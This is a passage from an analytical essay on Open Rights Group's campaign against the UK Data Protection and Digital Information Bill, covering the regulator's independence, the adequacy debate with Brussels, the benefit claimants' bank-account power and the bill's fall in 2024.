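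Edwards's position surprised at least one witness before the Commons committee. *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (Hansard, 2023) records that a Ms Irvine, whose clients used the codes, said she was concerned about the regulator's independence. ORG later suggested a reason for his support. The government had presented the appointment of a new Commissioner in 2021 as a first step in its reforms, and ORG observed that his views then matched the government's. ORG conceded that this did not prove a connection, and Edwards's success in changing the earlier plans counts against one.

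Didier Reynders, the European Commissioner for Justice, gave ORG stronger support in *Reply from Commissioner Reynders to LIBE Committee Chair DPDI Bill* (2023). He wrote to a committee of the European Parliament in August that many of the bill's changes did not seem to lower protection. But he said the approval of codes and the strategic priorities both raised concerns about the regulator's independence, and so about the UK's adequacy decision. Edwards considered such criticism "misinformed", judging by evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, and said he had discussed it with Reynders in person.

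In November 2023 ministers dropped the proposal that the Secretary of State approve the regulator's codes. The minister would instead have had 40 working days to recommend changes to a code. The regulator could have rejected them if it published its reasons, and the minister would then have had to lay the code before Parliament. *UK GDPR reforms move forward in UK Parliament*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, predicted that the change would ease concerns in Brussels. The concession met the main objection to the clause, though a minister could still have delayed a code. The strategic priorities remained in the bill. Edwards still supported the bill in the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s view on the DPDI Bill*, written shortly before Grand Committee. By then his main complaints were that it did not define high-risk uses of data and that the new power to obtain bank data was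 too loosely drafted.

### A regulator that rarely enforced the law

In December 2023, Open Rights Group's *Your chance to create a world-leading data watchdog*, a briefing for the Lords second reading, added the argument that the ICO was already too weak. In 2021–22 the ICO had issued four GDPR fines, totalling £633,000, but no GDPR enforcement notices, and it had secured no criminal prosecutions.

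ORG took its figures for the ICO's fines from Erdos's research. In November 2022 the ICO cut the Cabinet Office's fine from £500,000 to £50,000, which reduced the year's total to £183,000. ORG's March 2024 briefing gives the totals before and after this cut without explaining the difference. The figures cover one year and leave out penalties for nuisance calls and marketing, so they do not measure everything the regulator did. But Erdos also found that the ICO had closed the vast majority of complaints without formal action.

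The bill would have strengthened the regulator in some ways, by letting it compel people to attend interviews, demand documents and impose larger fines for nuisance calls. Erdos doubted that this would change much, because the ICO already had formidable powers and seldom used them. It had found widespread breaches in online advertising, for example, without using its GDPR powers to correct them.

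ORG proposed making the regulator answer to Parliament and the courts, so that independence from ministers would not leave it free to do very little. Open Rights Group's *The ICO Isn't Working and How Parliament Can Fix It* (2024), written for Grand Committee in March, backed amendments to do this. They would have given a select committee control of the regulator's budget and the power to choose the non-executive members of its board. They would also have let campaign groups complain about unlawful uses of data without first finding a victim to represent, and let a tribunal examine whether the regulator's response to a complaint was appropriate.

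The tribunal amendment would have made the most difference to individual complainants. A tribunal can order the ICO to make progress with a complaint, but in 2021 the Upper Tribunal held that this power covers only procedure. Jim Killock, ORG's executive director, was one of the complainants in that case. In 2022 a court decided that the ICO does not have to investigate every complaint. Someone who receives a prompt but poor answer from the ICO therefore has little recourse. However, reviewing the substance of the ICO's answers would have been expensive, and ORG later acknowledged that the tribunal lacked the capacity to hear the likely number of appeals.

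ORG's proposal to give a select committee control over appointments was risky. Erdos noted that the Commons committee responsible for the ICO had not completed any formal review of it in almost five years. ORG thought the new role would make MPs pay closer attention, which is plausible but untested. Its case for letting campaign groups make complaints was stronger, because some people fear retaliation or do not know that anyone has misused their data. ORG also wanted board members to wait two years after leaving before working for industries they had regulated.

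### The regulator since the 2025 Act

Labour's 2025 Act leaves out the ministerial powers that had worried ORG and Reynders, namely the statement of strategic priorities and the Secretary of State's power to recommend changes to codes. Ministers can still require the regulator to write codes on new subjects.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the duties that the old bill set for the regulator. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) confirms that the regulator has a principal objective and must consider innovation and competition. The objective still includes promoting public trust, without the limit Erdos proposed. Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) lists the same duties on crime and security as the old bill, and a new duty to recognise that children may be less aware of the risks to their data and of their rights.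 The new objectives took effect on 20 August 2025, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement*. The Act also replaces the single Commissioner with an Information Commission led by a board, a change the government expected to make in early 2026.

Parliament did not adopt ORG's main proposals for making the regulator more accountable. Ministers keep their role in appointments, campaign groups still need a person's authority to complain on their behalf, and the tribunal's powers over complaints remain procedural.

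ORG had warned of this while Labour's bill was before Parliament. Its *ICO Alternative Annual Report 2023-24* welcomed the removal of ministers' powers but predicted that the regulator would feel "little institutional pressure to improve". The report also criticised a two-year trial in which the ICO fined public bodies only in the most serious cases. During the year under review, the ICO fined one public body, the Ministry of Defence, over a leak that endangered Afghans, and issued public reprimands in most other cases. Some organisations, including the ministry, had offended more than once, which ORG took as evidence that reprimands did not deter them.

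ORG blamed this caution on, among other things, defeats in court, new technologies and the vagueness of the duty to consider economic growth. It wanted the law to allow only one reprimand per organisation before tougher action, and a league table of how well public bodies answer access requests. Because the tribunal lacked capacity, ORG proposed a Data Rights Ombudsman to hear appeals from people dissatisfied with how the ICO handled their complaints.

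## The campaign and the fall of the bill

ORG began organising against the reform before the bill was introduced. The government announced a "Data Reform Bill" in the Queen's Speech of May 2022. On 10 June, ORG and its allies wrote to Nadine Dorries, then the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, to complain that her department was excluding them. According to Open Rights Group's *Open Letter to the DCMS* (2022), officials had gone back on an offer to meet a wide range of civil society groups while still inviting a few chosen parties to talk. The signatories called some of the proposals dangerous, but they asked Dorries only to reconsider and engage with them.

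Her department published its response to the consultation a week later, so the letter probably came too late to influence it. The complaint was reasonable, though, and a government supporter later gave it some unintended backing. In *Campaign reply*, her standard answer to constituents who wrote about data reform, the Conservative MP Cherilyn Mackrory (2023) explained that ministers had paused the first bill for "a co-design process with business leaders and data experts", but she did not mention civil society.

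ORG has since said that over 30 organisations signed the June letter. The published version lists 28 signatories, including ORG itself, a podcast and a public speaking studio.

### From letters to street stalls

ORG published its legal analysis of the bill on 19 October 2022. According to ORG's *Hands Off Our Data*, the group warned the press the same day that the bill would undermine a new code of practice protecting rape victims from "digital strip searches", meaning intrusive police searches of their phones and records. ORG released its campaign pack for local supporters later that month.

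The pack was mostly a manual for volunteers. Open Rights Group (ORG) asked them to write to their MPs through an online tool, send short letters to local newspapers and leave leaflets in cafes and libraries. Groups could visit an MP or run a Saturday street stall with three or four people, then send the local paper a photograph and a ready-made press release. ORG advised volunteers not to waste time on committed "fans of surveillance", because "you won't convert opponents".

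ORG illustrated each legal point with an invented case. In one, a minister changes the rules to make banks and shops send every transaction to the tax authority, HMRC, where an algorithm looks for fraud. A year later the government made a fairly similar proposal to search bank data, although it was looking for benefit fraud and put the power in the bill itself.

ORG first called the bill the "Data Discrimination Bill", a term it had to explain in its campaign pack. It later switched to "Data Grab Bill", which needs no explanation. The date of the change is uncertain because ORG also put the new name on older pages. For example, the web version of the pack is titled *Campaign Pack to Stop the Data Grab Bill* but still asks supporters to hand out leaflets against the "Data Discrimination Bill". ORG does not seem to have explained the switch, but the new name moved the emphasis from unfair treatment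 to the power of government and companies. That matched ORG's message by March 2023, when its policy manager, Abigail Burke, called the bill "a power grab by the government".

### The coalition

On 7 March 2023, Open Rights Group (2023) and 25 other signatories wrote to Michelle Donelan, who now ran the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This time they asked her to "scrap this bill and begin again", and to consult experts, civil society and ordinary citizens at the design stage. They objected that the bill would take rights away from individuals and give ministers influence over the regulator, as well as powers to permit new uses of data and approve transfers abroad.

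Donelan introduced the second version the next day. The signatories had criticised a text she was about to withdraw, but their objections still applied because much of it survived. ORG immediately called the new draft "an even greater threat to privacy". In its briefing for MPs the following month, it gave the number of signatories as 25, which is correct only if ORG itself is excluded.

Twenty of the 28 signatories of the June 2022 letter also signed the 2023 letter. Privacy and free speech groups such as Big Brother Watch and Privacy International were in the minority. The groups that signed both letters included the App Drivers & Couriers Union, United Tech and Allied Workers, Bail for Immigration Detainees, Migrants Organise, Keep Our NHS Public and StopWatch, which campaigns on police stop and search. The new signatories included Liberty, the health charity Medact and Bristol Copwatch.

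In *26 civil society groups call on government to stop the Data Grab*, ORG explained why it sought such allies. It argued that data protection matters especially to migrants, LGBTQ people and people from racialised backgrounds, because flawed and biased algorithms are spreading through every sector. It also noted that people had used the UK GDPR to challenge unfair dismissals and companies' use of public health data. Several signatories worked with people who needed these rights, such as drivers trying to find out why an app had dismissed them. These groups could probably also reach MPs with no interest in data protection itself. In May 2023 ORG wrote a separate briefing for migrants and those who work with them.

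ORG put more weight on business arguments when it addressed MPs. In April 2023 it told them that many firms opposed the bill, and cited an open letter to Donelan from 15 chief executives of software companies. It also said that some startups were "already fleeing the UK", but its only reference for this was a web post. That August, it used recent serious data breaches at the Electoral Commission and the Police Service of Northern Ireland to warn against the bill. Both breaches happened under the existing law, so they show why data protection matters but not what the bill would have changed.

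Mackrory's reply is an example of what a constituent who wrote to a Conservative MP might receive. She promised less paperwork, larger fines for nuisance calls and £4.7bn in savings, and said that the UK would keep its adequacy decision. She did not discuss automated decisions, the regulator's independence or the power MPs had approved three weeks earlier concerning benefit claimants' bank accounts.

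### The appeal to Brussels

In July 2023 ORG and its allies turned to the European Commission, which could withdraw the adequacy decision. The prospect of this might make ministers reconsider the bill.

Twenty-four organisations and four individuals signed the letter, published as People vs Big Tech's *Open Letter to the EU Commission regarding UK's data bill*. ORG described them correctly at the time but later referred to all 28 signatories as organisations. Most of the groups were based on the continent or worked internationally, and only ORG, Big Brother Watch and Privacy International had also signed the letters to Dorries and Donelan. One of the individuals was Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases had led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down two agreements on sending data to the United States. The signatories asked the Commission to acknowledge publicly that the conditions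 for adequacy were about to change, and to be ready to repeal the adequacy decision if the bill became law.

They argued that the bill would turn the UK into a "leaky valve". A company could bring Europeans' data to the UK under the adequacy decision and replace the names with codes. Under the bill's narrower definition of personal data, the records might then count as anonymous, and the company could send them without safeguards to a country with weak data protection. Ministers could also approve transfers to such countries directly. This was the best part of the letter because it showed how a change in British law could affect people in the EU who had never dealt with a British organisation.

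The signatories were wrong, however, to say that the adequacy decision assumed the UK would keep following the EU's rules. Reynders, the Commissioner responsible, wrote the following month that the Commission had fully considered the possibility of divergence when it adopted the decision in 2021. It had therefore set the decision to expire in June 2025 unless renewed. Adequacy depended on whether the UK's protection remained essentially equivalent to the EU's.

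Reynders was answering a letter from the European Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE), whose members had visited London in November 2022 and questioned the Information Commissioner in May 2023. The committee's chair, Juan Fernando López Aguilar (2023), asked the Commission whether the bill met the test of essential equivalence. He noted that the UK presented the bill at home as a break with EU overregulation and in Brussels as a minor modernisation. "Both of the above statements cannot be true," he wrote. Ministers could have answered that a law can cut paperwork without lowering protection, but they had invited suspicion by promoting the bill as a benefit of Brexit.

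On 8 March 2024, the committee asked for an updated assessment. In *Letter to Commissioner Reynders from LIBE Committee Chair DPDI Bill*, López Aguilar (2024) complained that the Commons had passed the bill with many controversial provisions unchanged. One was the abolition of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversaw the exchange of DNA and fingerprint data with EU police forces. He also cited the regulator's lack of independence, but did not mention that ministers had given up the power to approve its codes of practice, one of the two changes Reynders had singled out.

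ORG publicised these exchanges and sometimes read too much into them. It said in *UK data protection proposals jeopardise adequacy agreement warns EU committee* that the Commission had confirmed at least twice that the risk of revocation was "real". In his August letter, Reynders had said that some changes could call adequacy into question and that the Commission could suspend or repeal its decision at any time, but he did not say how likely this was.

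In April 2024 the committee also wrote to the House of Lords committee on European affairs, which was holding an inquiry into adequacy. Its letter criticised the new definition of personal data and the rules on transfers abroad, much as ORG and its allies had done. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Written Evidence (DAT0013)*, which the Lords committee received on 7 May, the government said it could "see no reason" why the reforms should prevent renewal. Fourteen other countries, including Japan and Canada, had adequacy decisions, often with laws that differed more from the EU's than the UK's would. The Commission had never revoked or suspended a decision, although the department acknowledged that the EU's Court of Justice had annulled two.

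### What losing adequacy would have cost

ORG usually puts the cost of losing adequacy at £1bn to £1.6bn. The figure comes from *The cost of data inadequacy*, a report by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, and University College London's European Institute. They published it in November 2020, before the bill was introduced and before the EU had granted the UK an adequacy decision. ORG's director, Jim Killock, endorsed the report's warning when it appeared.

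The researchers estimated what each affected firm would pay to keep receiving data from the EU, ranging from £3,000 for a micro business to about £163,000 for a large one. They multiplied these amounts by the number of firms likely to need such data, which they inferred from online sales and export figures. New Economics Foundation's *UK companies could face new costs up to £1.6bn* (2020) explains that the researchers assumed every firm would obey the law and that British firms would bear 50% to 75% of the cost.

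ORG repeatedly and wrongly described the estimate as the cost "in legal fees alone". It also includes the work of finding out what data a firm sends and receives, and legal fees make up between half and two-thirds of the assumed cost per firm. In December 2023 ORG cited the same report for an administrative cost of "over 1.2bn pounds", without explaining why it had changed the figure. As ORG correctly told MPs, the figure leaves out the cost of lost trade and investment.

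The government's estimate of the compliance costs was much lower, at £190m to £460m. But the government also expected British firms to lose £210m to £420m in exports each year if adequacy were lost, and put the total value of keeping it at about £2bn over ten years. The official figures therefore support ORG's claim that losing adequacy would have been expensive, and the two sides disagreed mainly about whether it would happen.

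### The Commission's decision

The European Commission has not settled that disagreement, because it never had to judge the DPDI Bill as law. In June 2025 it extended the UK's adequacy decision by six months so that it could assess Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act. On 19 December it renewed the decision until 27 December 2031 (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025).

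Some of ORG's objections applied to both the bill and the 2025 Act, and the renewal counts against those objections. The Act kept the "recognised legitimate interests" that organisations need not weigh against people's rights. The European Commission accepted this in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025) because the law lists the permitted purposes exhaustively, limits them to clear public interests and does not let public authorities rely on them for their official tasks. The Commission also found that the Act's changes as a whole, including the new rules on automated decisions, left protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

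But the Act omits the provisions that had alarmed Brussels most, namely the ministerial statement of priorities and the narrower definition of personal data. Much of the "leaky valve" argument depended on that definition. The renewal therefore does not show that the DPDI Bill would have passed the same test.

ORG had given a similar warning about the new law. Statewatch's *UK undermining data protection rights and putting EU agreements at risk* reports that in June 2025 ORG helped coordinate a letter in which seven organisations urged the Commission to reassess the UK's status. ORG also publicised the argument that renewal would show data protection to be "negotiable when trade or geopolitics are at stake". Politics may have played a part, but under that argument neither renewal nor refusal could have counted as evidence against the campaigners. A court might still agree with them, since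 individuals and organisations can challenge an adequacy decision.

The Commission also ended the exclusion of data transferred for immigration control from its 2021 decision. It had excluded this data because of the immigration exemption that ORG challenged in court. The UK has since amended the exemption, and the Commission now considers the exclusion unjustified.

### Benefit claimants' bank accounts

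Days before the Commons debate of 29 November 2023, ministers tabled amendments that ran, by ORG's count, to more than 150 pages. The most controversial would have let the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to search for accounts that received benefits and showed signs that the holder might not be entitled to them, such as savings above the limit. The department would not have needed to suspect anyone first. Ministers wanted to use this power to detect fraud and error, since banks hold information about savings that claimants may not have declared. Few voters had strong views about adequacy, but the new power could have affected the many who receive a benefit or a pension.

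Open Rights Group (ORG) objected first to the way ministers had introduced the amendments. In its December briefing, it told peers that the government had denied the Commons "a fair chance" to examine the bill, and called this "the last straw". It also said some MPs had admitted they had no idea what they were voting for. Its evidence was a social media post in which Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, reported the words of one MP, Flick Drummond. Even without this anecdote, ORG had grounds to complain about the timing, because MPs in committee had never seen the bank power.

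ORG was less fair in saying that the bill had lacked scrutiny from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Although the committee did not hold a full inquiry, its chair, Harriet Harman, wrote on its behalf that it was "troubled by the overall approach to data protection" in the bill.

In its December briefing, ORG wrote mainly about the regulator and did not discuss bank accounts. By May 2024, it listed the bank account power first among the bill's faults. ORG described it as a power to "snoop on the bank accounts" of anyone receiving any benefit, including the State Pension. The wording was loaded, but ORG was right about how many people the power could reach.

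Labour left the power to make banks check benefit claimants' accounts out of its data bill, but brought back a narrower version in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025. The new power applies at first to Universal Credit, Employment and Support Allowance and Pension Credit, and excludes the State Pension. The widest form of the power, which ORG had opposed, therefore did not become law, but banks can still be required to check the accounts of claimants who are not suspected of anything.

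### How the bill fell

By May 2024 the bill had finished its committee stage in the Lords. It still needed a report stage and third reading there, and the Commons would then have had to consider any Lords amendments. On 14 May the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, did not agree to a motion consenting to the parts of the bill that fell within its powers. This was awkward for ministers, but Westminster can legislate without such consent.

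Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May. According to Senedd's *Legislative Consent*, the parliamentary session ended on 24 May and Parliament dissolved on 30 May. Unfinished bills are lost at dissolution. In the few days beforehand, known as the "wash-up", the government and the opposition agree which remaining bills to pass quickly, sometimes without their disputed parts. The DPDI Bill was not among those chosen. The law firm Lewis Silkin suggested that a new government could still revive it under a carry-over motion, but such a motion only carries a bill between sessions of the same Parliament.

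The simplest explanation for the bill's fall is lack of time. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that the bill had "seemed destined to pass" if Parliament had enough time, because it was far advanced and Labour, the main opposition party, largely did not oppose it. Labour did force votes on several data protection clauses in the Commons, but it was trying to change the bill rather than stop it, and nothing suggests that the Lords were about to reject the bill.

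The wash-up exists for bills that have run out of time, so lack of time alone does not explain why the parties did not rescue this one. Lewis Silkin's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill dropped* (2024) reports commentary that the bank power was too controversial for the parties to agree. This is plausible, but the firm did not name the commentators or cite anyone involved in the negotiations. Ministers could in theory have saved the rest of the bill by dropping the power. With only two days left after the announcement, they may also have prioritised other bills.

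ORG claimed some credit for the bill's fall. In its *Demise of the DPDI is good news for data protection* (2024), Killock said that the fall was "not just down to good timing" and argued that civil society had helped by challenging the bill. If the dispute over bank accounts did keep the bill out of the wash-up, that supports his argument, because campaigners had helped to make the bank account power controversial. But ORG shared that work with others, including Big Brother Watch, and had spent most of its campaign on other clauses.

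The bill's longest delay was the six months between the cancelled debate of September 2022 and the second version of March 2023. It began with a change of Prime Minister, and ministers used it to consult business. If the government had continued with the first version, Parliament would probably have passed it well before the election. ORG told MPs in April 2023 that "strong civil society opposition" had accompanied the bill's delays, along with confusion in the civil service, but it gave no evidence that the opposition had caused them.
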